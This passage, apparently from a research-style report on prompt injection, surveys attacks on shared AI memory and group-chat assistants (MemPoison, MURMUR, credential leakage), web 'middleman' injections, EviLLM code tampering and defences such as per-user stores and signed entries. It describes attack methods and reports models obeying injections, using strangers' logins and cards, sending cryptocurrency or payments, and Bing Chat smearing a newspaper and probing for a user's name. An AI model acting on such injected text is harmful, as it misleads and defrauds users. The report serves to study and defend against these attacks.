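MINJA relies on the application saving each exchange more or less whole. Many memory systems instead use a model to pick out the important facts and reword them, which can remove the text the attack depends on. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to survive this step.

The attacker plants a false statement that should come back only when a later question contains a chosen trigger. He joins the trigger and the falsehood in one sentence that makes sense as a whole, so the system is less likely to separate them. He also makes the trigger resemble a name, because models tend to copy names exactly when they reword a text. Finally, he uses a search program to choose a trigger τ that pulls any text containing it towards one place in the embedding space. Part of what the program minimises is

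*L* = (1/*B*) Σᵢ ‖ *E*( *T*(τ, *x*ᵢ) ) − μ ‖²

where *T* works the trigger into each of *B* sample texts *x*ᵢ, *E* gives the embedding of the result, and μ is the average of those embeddings. A small *L* means that texts with the trigger lie close together, so a question containing it is likely to retrieve the planted memory. Another part of the calculation keeps this cluster away from ordinary texts, so the memory stays out of ordinary conversations.

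The attack's highest success rate across the agents and memory systems in the study was 95 per cent. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the assistant uses, because a trigger optimised on one model also worked on others.

Shared assistants are already common in workplaces. Wang and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Tag, a Slack assistant in which one agent serves everyone in a channel and builds up context about it. Any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can say something that the agent later uses when answering the others. But the attack affects only members whose requests contain the trigger. The attacker might hide the trigger in a document that the victim asks the assistant to summarise, or choose a phrase the victim often uses.

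### Assistants in group chats

In a group chat, an attack may not depend on retrieval, because the model can read the whole transcript before each reply. One member's message therefore stays in its context when it responds to the others. In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call this kind of attack cross-user poisoning.

In one example, a member asks the assistant to include a link in all reminders, supposedly so that people can find more information. The assistant agrees, and when another member asks about her reminder, it gives her the link, which leads to a phishing site.

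The usual defence against indirect injection is to treat retrieved text as data and ignore any commands in it. That doesn't help here because the attacker is a user, and the assistant is supposed to follow users' instructions. A coworker could have a good reason to set a rule for everyone's reminders. Patlan and colleagues think models handle this badly because they learn to distinguish broad roles, such as system and user, but not one user from another.

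The researchers adapted 111 tasks from existing benchmarks, covering airline bookings, office work and Slack, and combined them with 14 attacks. A language model played the human users. The table shows average success rates with one attack and one legitimate task in each session, with and without a commercial filter that scans messages for injections.

| Model | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
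| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

The same models almost always ignored standard injections hidden in documents. On the Slack tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 followed 1 per cent of these, compared with 98 per cent of the attacks from another user. The document injections were well-known templates from 2024, so a more inventive attacker would probably have succeeded more often. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that resistance to one kind of injection is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

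The attacks also persisted after the attacker stopped writing. In sessions with five legitimate tasks, most successful attacks affected at least four of them. Patlan and colleagues also attacked two real products, using their own accounts on a private Discord server. After they bypassed Continua's safeguards, it put a malicious link in another user's reminder. ElizaOS transferred cryptocurrency to another user's account.

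### One model call for several robots

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) isolates the effect of a shared context, using a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini controls several household robots. Normally, one model call receives every robot's observations and returns an action for each robot. The researchers added an injection to only one robot's observations, as if that robot had read a notice on the counter. The notice might tell the robot to smash a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave.

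When the robots shared one model call, the injection could spread to teammates whose own observations contained nothing malicious. How much it affected them depended on how the prompt was assembled and which robot the attack targeted. Giving each robot its own call made the attacks less successful but did not fully remove the weakness, because the robot that reads the malicious notice still has it in its prompt.

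The researchers ran each attack condition only five times, so the results are rough. The robots could not read signs, and the researchers inserted the text directly, which removed any chance of a reading error. But the comparison shows that a teammate can follow an injection just because its observations are in the same prompt as the injection, even if nothing is stored in memory.

### Contamination without an attacker

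Sharing can cause the same kind of failure even when every user is honest. A user may give the assistant an instruction that makes sense for her own work, and the assistant may later apply it to someone else's. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, one user asks for a count of last year's patients and defines "last year" as the past 12 months. The next user asks for the same count but means the calendar year. The assistant silently applies the first user's definition and answers two, when the correct answer is zero.

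The researchers wrote 34 such instructions and tested them with GPT-4o. They used two sets of hospital data with a shared memory, and MURMUR's Slack workspace with a shared transcript. They paired each instruction with up to three related tasks from other users. The assistant completed all of these tasks correctly without the contamination.

| Shared material | Contaminated results | After cleaning |
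|---|---|---|
| Slack transcript | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital memory (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital memory (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |

Some of these instructions changed the meaning of a term, such as "last year". Others changed how the assistant processed data, for instance by rounding costs, or changed the whole procedure. In the Slack tests, one user agreed that the assistant should leave out messages with links when counting activity, because they are usually automated. When another user asked for a ranking of users by total messages, the assistant again left out messages with links.

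The researchers deliberately chose instructions and tasks that would conflict, so these rates don't measure how often contamination happens in practice. But the model often fails to detect the conflict, and the user may not notice it either. In the eICU tests, 98 per cent of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal, and 2 per cent produced no answer.

The last column gives the results when another model removed personal preferences and local rules from each exchange before the application saved it. This worked well on the transcript, which is only text. The hospital memory also contains code, and the model removed the sentence about rounding but left the rounding function in place. A rule that affects a whole procedure is even harder to remove, because no single line contains it.

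Selecting which past collaborations to reuse also only partly protects against a deliberate attack. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested a malicious agent that plants false records in a memory it shares with other agents. The attack was less effective against a system that selectively processes past collaborations before reusing them, but it still outperformed earlier insider attacks on every benchmark.

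### Separate stores and labels of ownership

The most direct remedy is to stop one user's material from entering another's context. Lin and colleagues call this principal-scoped retrieval and list it among five requirements for governing an agent's memory. If each user has a separate store, an attacker has to get into several accounts to reach several people. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still do so by hijacking accounts, but each successful hijacking would compromise only one account.

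Patlan and colleagues tried a weaker separation that keeps some of the benefits of a group assistant. A small model grouped users by task, and the assistant received only messages from the relevant task. Attacks across tasks fell to zero in all three environments. GPT-4.1 also completed fewer legitimate Slack tasks, 66.7 per cent instead of 81.3, because the sorting sometimes hid messages that a user needed. Its completion rate fell by less than 3 points on airline tasks and rose slightly on office tasks. An attacker could still reach users working on the same task.

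Labels of ownership leave the material in a common store but tell the model whose it is. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested them with saved passwords, using seven models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol. They divided the risk into three parts:

Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(use | exposure) × Pr(change | use)

Exposure means that another user's password enters the agent's context. Use means that the agent acts with that password, and change means that something in that user's account is different afterwards.

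In a store of 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users, the search returned somebody else's login for 84.7 per cent of the apps that the tasks required. The researchers tried 54 ways of setting up the notes and the search, and only separating the store by user prevented this. The agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek did so in at most 3 of 60 runs for each style of note. But when the memory lacked the user's own login and presented a single stranger's login as hers, all seven models used it in at least 28 of 35 runs. In one run, DeepSeek used the stranger's saved card to buy the earbuds that the user had asked for, and it passed every check in the benchmark.

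In otherwise identical tests, naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. However, when the memory was accurate, each model completed three to five fewer tasks successfully. Naming the wrong owner brought back most of the misuse, so the application should take the owner's name from the login system and not from anything a user types.

These labels, which So and colleagues recommend as a second layer behind access control, prevent honest mistakes about accounts. They are less likely to stop an attack like MINJA, because an entry about patient 1 could correctly name the attacker as its author and the model might still copy the entry's reasoning.

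### Signed entries and majority verdicts

Operators who want to keep a common store could try to filter out malicious entries instead. Sunil and colleagues built a filter that gives each entry a trust score before storing it. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 entries, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries and gave each a perfect score, although 54 of them were attacks. Dong and colleagues had similar trouble using GPT-4o as a detector. With instructions written for the patient attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious questions in that attack but none in the shopping tests. With a general warning to look for risks, it caught some in both, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients.

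Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that no fixed filter based on content alone can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant entry that contains a false claim. Sharma proposes a two-part alternative.

The first defence marks each entry's origin with a signature that outsiders cannot forge. When the application saves an entry, it computes the signature from the text, session and time with a secret key. It later ignores any entry without a valid signature. In tests on 15 company knowledge bases, this cut the success rate of unsigned injections from 93–100 per cent to zero. It stops someone who has broken into the database, but an ordinary user can still attack through conversation, because the application signs whatever it saves from the conversation.

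The second part limits how much such a user can achieve with a few entries. The application retrieves *m* signed entries, draws *k* of them at random, and has the model answer from those alone. It repeats this five times. A second model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the application returns an answer with the most common verdict. If *t* of the *m* entries are malicious, the probability that a draw contains none of them is

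*P* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* entries from *m*. In the worst case, every draw with a malicious entry gives a malicious answer. The attacker then wins if this happens in at least three of the five draws:

δ = Σ C(5, *i*) (1 − *P*)ⁱ *P*⁵⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 3, 4, 5

With 20 retrieved entries, one of them malicious, and draws of five, *P* is 0.75 and δ is 10.4 per cent. The measured attack success rate with the defence was 8.0 per cent over 450 trials, compared with 93–100 per cent without it. When attackers used ordinary questions to get the agent to write the malicious entry itself, the defence reduced the success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent.

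The guarantee weakens quickly if the attacker gets more entries into the search results. By the same formula, three malicious entries among the 20 would raise the limit to about 68 per cent. The attacker in MINJA submits 15 questions for each patient, so an operator would also need to restrict how much one user can add.

Each question takes five model runs plus the judging, which makes the assistant slower and more expensive. Utility on clean questions was 90 per cent with signatures alone and 85 per cent with both parts. The judge also has to recognise a malicious answer. Sharma's tests used a false claim chosen in advance, but a company usually wouldn't know which of its policies an attacker had falsified.

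If an attack gets through anyway, deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent may already have summarised it or used it to write new procedures. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which removing harmful skills from an agent restored little of its lost performance. Removing everything the agent had derived from them restored more, but not all.

### What users lose without shared memory

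An assistant that keeps a separate memory for each employee can't use what it learns from one to help another. Sunil and colleagues consider shared memory necessary in their hospital example because a question one staff member has asked can be useful to the rest. With separate memories, the assistant would have to work out the same database query again for each doctor.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. They tested four models on three benchmarks, comparing private memories with ShareMem, a system that shares general procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. For example, ShareMem might share the steps for booking a hotel, including a reminder to check the user's budget, but not anyone's budget.

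| Benchmark | Gain from sharing procedures |
|---|---|
| Steps completed on websites | 2.35 to 4.10 points |
| Personalised tasks such as deliveries and travel | 1.25 to 2.46 points |
| Coding over many sessions | 0.16 to 2.91 points |

The website test favours sharing because the researchers removed each user's own experience of the site being tested. They found that sharing helps most when a user has little relevant experience, so keeping memories private would probably hurt a new employee more than someone who has used the assistant for years.

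Sharing preferences as well often made the results worse. On the coding benchmark, Gemma scored 56.2 with private memories and 50.1 when it also had access to other users' preferences, even though the system labelled them as someone else's. Gemini fell from 68.1 to 63.0, while Qwen improved by about a point. Nobody was attacking these systems, and the models were probably applying other people's coding rules to the user's program, much as Yang and colleagues' assistant did with "last year".

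An operator could therefore keep preferences and passwords private and share only procedures, with little loss in performance. The shared procedures would remain open to attack, since a user could still try to teach the assistant a harmful way of doing a routine task. But the operator would have fewer shared entries to check, and none of them should need to mention a particular patient or bank account.

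## How does an attacker use the model as a middleman to reach its users?

In a middleman attack, the attacker publishes text where language models are likely to read it, then waits for a model to read it while answering someone's question, without knowing who that person will be. The attacker relies on the model to repeat a false claim, offer a link, recommend a product or take an unsafe action, such as sending the attacker money.

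Harm usually requires three things. The model has to read the text, it has to follow it, and the user has to act on the result:

Pr(harm) = Pr(read) × Pr(follow | read) × Pr(act | follow)

When an agent acts without asking anyone, the last factor is 1. Most experiments estimate only the middle factor, by putting the text directly into the model's input. Surveys of the live web estimate none of the three factors, because they count pages that contain injections, whether or not a model has opened them.

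### Getting the page read

An attacker who publishes a web page doesn't need to know anything about the people it will reach, whereas one who emails a clerk has to know something about her. But the email will usually reach her inbox, while the page has to compete with everything else on the web about the same subject. The attacker therefore studies the subject, guesses what people will search for, and tries to get his page near the top of the results. Greshake and colleagues suggested in 2023 that attackers could do this with search engine optimisation (SEO), the techniques that ordinary businesses use to rise in search rankings.

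An attacker can also partly select victims by choosing the subject of a page. Most people who ask how to log in to a cryptocurrency service have an account there, so a page about logging in will mostly reach people with something to steal.

An attacker may not need his own page, since he can post on a forum that search engines already rank highly. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested this on three systems that run many searches and then write a report. The researchers planted about 13 words in the short extracts that appear in search results. They targeted one page, three pages or a whole website, and the ranges below cover all three cases.

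| System | Read the planted text | Mentioned it in the report | Mentioned it, if read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6–66.7% | 30.7–40.9% | 50.6–61.9% |
| STORM | 76.2–90.3% | 37.1–51.4% | 48.6–56.9% |
| OmniThink | 57.4–86.4% | 20.0–32.8% | 23.1–41.7% |

The middle column is the first multiplied by the last. For Co-STORM with one page targeted, 0.606 × 0.506 is about 0.307. Getting the text read more often did not always get it mentioned more often. When the researchers targeted a whole website instead of three pages, OmniThink read the text more often (86.4 per cent against 78.7) but mentioned it less often (20.0 per cent against 32.8). Co-STORM cited the poisoned source every time it read the text, which could make a planted claim look researched.

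After a public draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already attempting such attacks, but nobody has counted the readers who took the wrong supplement.

A planted post that only states a falsehood is not strictly a prompt injection, because the model uses the text as information instead of following it as an instruction. In practice, the user can get the same answer whether the attacker writes a page that instructs the model to treat it as the official source or one that simply states that it is the official source.

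### A search assistant that discredited a newspaper

Greshake and colleagues gave the first full account of this kind of attack. They described the model as a layer between users and the information they ask for, and said that attackers can manipulate this layer and users may trust it too much. A person who visits a dubious website can see its design and address, but if a search assistant reads the site for her, she gets the content in the assistant's confident voice instead.

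In one demonstration, researchers hid text in a web page telling Bing Chat not to give any answers from *The New York Times*. When they asked for the day's US headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When they asked about the newspaper itself, Bing Chat answered that it was known for misinformation and had lost credibility. Asked for evidence, Bing Chat summarised a Wikipedia article on controversies about the paper and the paper's list of corrections. In one session it cited a report that Twitter had removed the newspaper's verification mark, which has nothing to do with accuracy.

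The sources were real articles, so a user who clicked on them would have had to read them closely to see that they didn't support the conclusion.

In tests of prompt injection, Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and offered the user a fake Amazon gift card that required her to verify her account. The gift card injection contained no instructions on how to persuade her, but Bing Chat added that the offer would soon expire. In another test, the researchers asked about the weather, and Bing Chat began asking personal questions to learn the user's real name. It kept returning to the subject in later replies.

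Bing Chat ran on GPT-4 in early 2023, and current models resist plain hidden commands much better. To avoid exposing real users to a public injection, the researchers put the text in local files and opened them beside the assistant, so they never tested whether a search would have found the page. They involved no outside users and reported no success rates, though they noted that many of their injections worked on the first attempt.

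### What surveys of the live web have found

Three years later, researchers began to count injections on public pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 copy of the web for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two further sources brought their total to 15,387 injections.

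Most of these had nothing to do with reaching users. An injection can appear in more than one row of this table.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, website or person | 1,521 |
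| Obtain a system prompt or other secrets | 13 |

Many of the people who wrote these injections were website owners trying to keep automated visitors out, so "attacker" is an odd word for some of them, such as a person protecting her own biography. The 1,521 promotional injections come closest to the middleman attack, because they work only if the model passes something on to its users. They include 1,040 that promote content or products and 542 that demand a citation.

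Injections also tend to last. Of the pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then. A middleman attacker can therefore wait, since leaving a page up costs almost nothing.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs with plain text, and in about 1 per cent or less with the other formats. Closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs, and small open models in 50 of 1,200. The researchers suggest that plain text is riskier because it lacks the formatting that would show the instruction was hidden.

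The low rates are partly due to technical errors. When the models received a page's full HTML code, a fifth of the runs failed because the page was too long. The sample also contained many crude pranks, so the result is a poor guide to how well a carefully written attack would do. The survey did not look for injections with unfamiliar wording or in languages other than English, and it could miss pages that show an injection only to AI agents.

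Google scanned several monthly copies of the web, each with two to three billion pages, and published its results in April 2026. The scan left out most social media. The injections it found included pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and traps that send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the growth may have started from very few cases. Most of the injections looked like experiments by individual website owners.

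The security firm Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither report found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one of Forcepoint's ten examples gave an agent full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, an attack that needs an agent able to spend money. Another told the model to credit a named consultant for the page's content and encourage the user to hire him, which would work on any chatbot that reads the page.

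Forcepoint describes the PayPal text as a weapon ready for immediate use because its instructions are so specific. Those instructions are evidence of what the attacker intended, but they don't show that an agent has ever paid him.

### Pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a more complete operation. Someone had built a documentation website for a fake Python library and filled the site's code with keywords that a programmer, or a programmer's agent, might search for when an installation fails. Hidden text presented a payment of $3 (about 0.0012 ether) as the normal way to get a missing licence key. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site produced a fake key.

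The attacker put the same demand in the page's structured data, a block of labelled facts that websites provide for search engines. Zscaler thinks some agents give structured data more weight than ordinary text. The site also showed human visitors the payment options, so the attacker could earn money from people as well as agents. Ten of his code repositories on GitHub linked to similar sites.

Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and paying, and ran it on 26 models with simulated money and no spending limit. Four models made the payment: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The payments took place only in a sandbox, though Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact".

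The evidence from real payments is even weaker. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so it may have come from earlier schemes. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. If so, the attacker needs many small payments, and a middleman attack suits that goal better than researching one victim for $3.

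Zscaler's second case was a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models to rank the imitation first for searches about logging in to DeBank or whether it was safe. Zscaler asked the 26 models which addresses were trustworthy:

- When the official site was also among the pages, no model accepted the imitation.
- When the other pages did not include the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
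- When the model saw only the imitation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

The attacker therefore benefits from keeping the genuine page out of what the model reads, as well as getting his own page in. This should be hard when the genuine page belongs to a well-known company with a strong search ranking, and easier when it belongs to a small firm or when the product doesn't exist, as with the Python library.

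### Tools for sale

The security firm Proofpoint found that criminals have also begun to advertise tools and frameworks for indirect injection for sale on underground forums, and described the tools as still experimental. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) adds that some sellers charge by subscription. The best-known report on the subject, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026), summarises Proofpoint's findings, so it isn't separate evidence.

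A second firm, Bitsight, tracked posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67 per cent. The count combines all three subjects, so much of the rise could come from general interest in agents. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI topic.

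Sellers may be cheating their buyers with tools that don't work. Bitsight could not verify one seller's claim that his hacking agent had found 1,072 weaknesses. The forum posts show that some people expect to make money from indirect injection, but neither firm identified anyone who lost money to these tools.

### Planting a recommendation

The clearest commercial use so far comes from ordinary companies, which use the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier to instruct an assistant to remember them as trusted sources. In the original research on these buttons, Microsoft (2026) found that every case involved a real business, including a security vendor, and none involved hackers.

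Microsoft traced the practice to a free software package and website plugins whose makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. A company can add such a button without understanding how injection works. Most of the prompts were requests for a short endorsement, but some were attempts to store whole passages of marketing copy. Several of the prompts came from health and finance sites, and one promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website.

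These attacks use the assistant as a middleman, although the user has to click a button first. The company doesn't know who will click it, and the assistant carries an endorsement into that person's later conversations.

Microsoft found attempts at such attacks and reports that their effect varied between assistants and changed over time. Some behaviours that researchers had reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. Microsoft's most striking example, in which a finance chief signs a multi-year contract because of a planted recommendation, is hypothetical, as are its examples about child safety and investment.

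*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes StakeBench, a benchmark in which researchers ran 3,168 attacks on two shopping agents. Indirect injections succeeded between 41.67 and 68.16 per cent of the time. In one test, the researchers changed a product's picture but not its text or ratings, and the agents chose it 76.67 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent.

StakeBench also found that a shopper can get an acceptable recommendation while the attack harms a competing seller. The shopper may be satisfied with her purchase and have no reason to complain. The seller who lost the sale probably won't notice the attack either, because he wasn't part of the conversation.

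An injected instruction to recommend a brand can also backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) asked models to recommend wireless earbuds after reading 40 documents in Korean. The researchers edited a single blog post to include an explicit instruction to recommend one brand. The instruction appeared in three places and made the post about 10 per cent longer. Models with safety training then tended to suppress that brand. If the effect is reliable, an attacker could exploit it by planting a clumsy injection in favour of a rival. A company might also lose recommendations if an overenthusiastic fan or marketing agency planted an injection on its behalf.

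### When the reader has a decision to make

Some injections target people whose job is to judge something, such as the recruiter from the first example. An applicant who sends a CV with a hidden line to one employer is making a single-user attack, but it becomes a middleman attack if he puts the same line in a public profile for any recruiter's software to find.

Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections promoting job candidates on 40 web pages. That number excludes CVs sent privately, which are probably far more common. The researchers also found injections that employers put on application forms to catch applicants who use AI.

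Academic papers are a similar case. In July 2025, *The Guardian* reported that scientists were hiding text in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI. A scientist who does this knows which journal or conference will receive the paper, but usually doesn't know who will review it, and doesn't know whether any reviewer will use a model. If one does and the hidden text works, an editor might read a favourable report with a human reviewer's name on it. No one knows how often this has changed a decision. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42 at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, lists both CVs and papers among the "low-impact or anecdotal" cases that came before more malicious ones.

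Unit 42's main example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented comments. The attacker used hidden text on the page to tell any model reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. The immediate target is a company's review system, but the attacker wants to reach the shoppers who will see the advertisement if it passes. Unit 42 found the text in December 2025 and calls it the first case of its kind, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a working review system.

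*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, November 2026) tests compliance documents more systematically. It studies models that turn suppliers' documents into official records, such as chemical hazard summaries, inspection reports and customs classifications. An engineer or customs officer may then rely on the record without opening the original.

The researchers wrote realistic documents for six such tasks and tried five kinds of injection on five models: instructions to ignore part of the task, leave something out, change a true fact, break the required format or leak information. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1 per cent succeeded.

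| Model | Successful injections |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The average depends heavily on the choice of models, since three of the five are small and old. (The paper calls the Claude model both Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.) Half the attempts put the injection at the end of the user's prompt, which a supplier normally couldn't do. Those attempts succeeded 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent when the researchers hid the injection in the document.

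Instructions to change a fact worked best in every task, with success rates from 74 per cent for procurement to 97 per cent for maintenance records. Claude Sonnet never followed the instructions to ignore its task but changed the fact in 45 per cent of attempts, while GPT-4o changed it every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an injection looks like an ordinary correction. A user might well tell a model that a figure in a document is wrong.

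A dishonest supplier could print the false figure on the sheet, and the model would probably copy it. With an injection, the visible text of the sheet can stay correct while the model generates a false record. An inspector who reads only the sheet would find nothing wrong, and the supplier could blame the software. To catch the error, the inspector would have to compare the record with the sheet, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

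The researchers used software to search the output for text showing that an attack had succeeded. For some injections, this text was a phrase announcing that the attack had worked, which any attentive reader would notice. The results therefore show how often the models complied, but don't estimate how many false records would have passed an inspection.

### EviLLM: flawed code from a trusted assistant

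Programmers also rely on a model's work when they accept code it has written. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, October 2026) showed how an outsider could make ChatGPT answer a programmer's innocent request with code that had security flaws. The flaws came from 13 recognised classes.

The researchers built two versions. In the first, the attacker gets into the programmer's ChatGPT account, for example with a stolen password, and edits the Custom Instructions, which are standing preferences that ChatGPT adds to every prompt. In June 2025, changing them triggered no notification, even from another continent, and the programmer could see them only in the settings.

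The second version uses a malicious browser extension, which can change the programmer's prompt or the code that comes back. Changing the code takes time and a slow reply might make her suspicious, so the extension has the flawed code generated while ChatGPT is still writing its answer. It also needs permission to read and change the clipboard, which programmers usually use to move code to their editor.

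Whether EviLLM is a prompt injection depends on the version of the attack. Editing the user's Custom Instructions counts, because the model then follows the attacker's text against the user's wishes. An extension that rewrites the user's prompt counts for the same reason. If the extension leaves the prompt alone and replaces the code ChatGPT wrote, nothing has been injected into ChatGPT. That version is closer to ordinary malware, even if another model wrote the replacement code.

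Neither version is a middleman attack as defined here, because the attacker places his text in the victim's account or browser, not in outside content for the model to find. If he chose a particular victim, it is a single-user attack. If he bought a thousand stolen passwords or put the extension in a public store, it is as hard to classify as the browser extensions discussed earlier. The study is still relevant to middleman attacks because its participants, like anyone who receives an altered answer, had to notice that something was wrong with the answer.

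Although they had experience in programming and security, 7 of 8 participants missed the flaws with the Custom Instructions, and 10 of 13 missed them with the extension. Thirteen of the 21 had rarely or never considered such an attack.

### Do people believe, click or check?

Twenty-one people are too few for a precise estimate. Programmers also miss flaws in code that nobody has tampered with, so a fair measure of the attack would need to compare how often they miss flaws in tampered and untampered code. But Ryu and colleagues showed real people altered answers, which hardly any of the other research does. Greshake and colleagues played the user themselves, Zscaler's agent had no human supervisor, and Khodayari and colleagues stopped once a model had written its summary. Microsoft states that people don't always verify an assistant's recommendations as they would a stranger's advice, but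 its report includes no test of this.

Greshake and colleagues cite indirect evidence from research in which a chatbot's advice affected people's judgement even though they knew it came from a chatbot. They also cite a study of AI search engines in which the answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations. Fluency and apparent usefulness are therefore poor signs that an answer's sources support it. Both findings date from 2023 or earlier, and users may since have learned from chatbots' mistakes or become used to trusting them.

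How well a user can check an answer also depends on the attacker's goal. She can inspect a link before clicking and may be suspicious of an unfamiliar address. A false claim is harder to check if the cited source is the attacker's own page, because that page will repeat the claim. Flawed code may still run without errors. A biased recommendation may be the hardest to detect, since the product is real and perhaps quite good, and the answer omits the better alternative.

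The model's answer may include a warning about the injection. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, closed commercial models flagged the injection in 25.1 per cent of runs, and small models in 4.8 per cent. In six cases, a model detected the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. A user would probably notice an answer in German, but if the injection had changed a price or a safety limit, she would have to decide whether to trust the rest of an answer that came with a warning. None of these studies tested how people respond to such warnings.

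Looking for a second source seems the most promising check, since the fake DeBank site fooled none of the 26 models when they could also see the official site. A person can do the same by typing an address she already knows or consulting a source the assistant didn't suggest. Asking the same assistant for evidence is much less useful. When the researchers questioned Bing Chat's verdict on *The New York Times*, it offered evidence it had found while still under the injection's influence.

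## How many people can one injection affect?

The expected number of victims is the number of people who use an assistant while an injection is in place, multiplied by the chance that the injection harms any one of them. As in a middleman attack, that chance has three parts:

*V* = *N* × Pr(read) × Pr(obey | read) × Pr(harm | obey)

*N* is the number of users in a given period, and Pr(read) is the chance that a user's sessions load the injected text during that period. Nobody has measured all four factors for a real attack, so every number in this table is invented. Each column covers one week.

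| Invented example | Email to one clerk | Public web page | Shared company memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 10,000,000 | 500 |
| Chance that a user's session reads the text | 50% | 0.001% | 40% |
| Chance that the model then obeys | 10% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance that obeying causes harm | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Expected victims | 0.025 | 0.5 | 12 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor that matters most is the one with the most room to change. The email can have only one victim, and the clerk's assistant will quite likely read it, so the attacker gains most from making the model obey. The web page's number of victims depends mainly on how many sessions read it. A better search ranking could easily multiply that number by a hundred, while better wording could raise the 2 per cent at most fiftyfold. Many sessions already read the text in the company memory. The attack can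 affect at most the whole staff, and how close it gets to that limit depends on how often the model obeys and how often harm results.

These are averages, so 0.025 means about one victim for every 40 such emails. They also measure only the number of people affected, not the size of the loss. One clerk who pays $200,000 to the wrong supplier may matter more than 12 colleagues who get a wrong phone number.

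### How time multiplies the result

If new people keep coming across an injection, the number of victims grows in proportion to how long it stays up. The invented web page harms one person every two weeks, or 26 in a year. A year is a realistic lifetime, since Khodayari and colleagues found that many injected pages had contained an injection a year earlier.

The company memory is different because the same 500 people use it every week. Each of them has a weekly chance of harm of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4 per cent. If every week is a fresh chance, the expected number of victims after *T* weeks is

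*V*(*T*) = 500 × [ 1 − (1 − 0.024)ᵀ ]

This gives 108 victims after ten weeks and 359 after a year. Multiplying 12 by 52 would overstate the yearly total at 624, more people than the company employs. Finding the false entry after one week instead of ten would spare 96 of the 108.

A longer life adds no victims if the injection stays in one user's private memory.

### Users who share a model share its weaknesses

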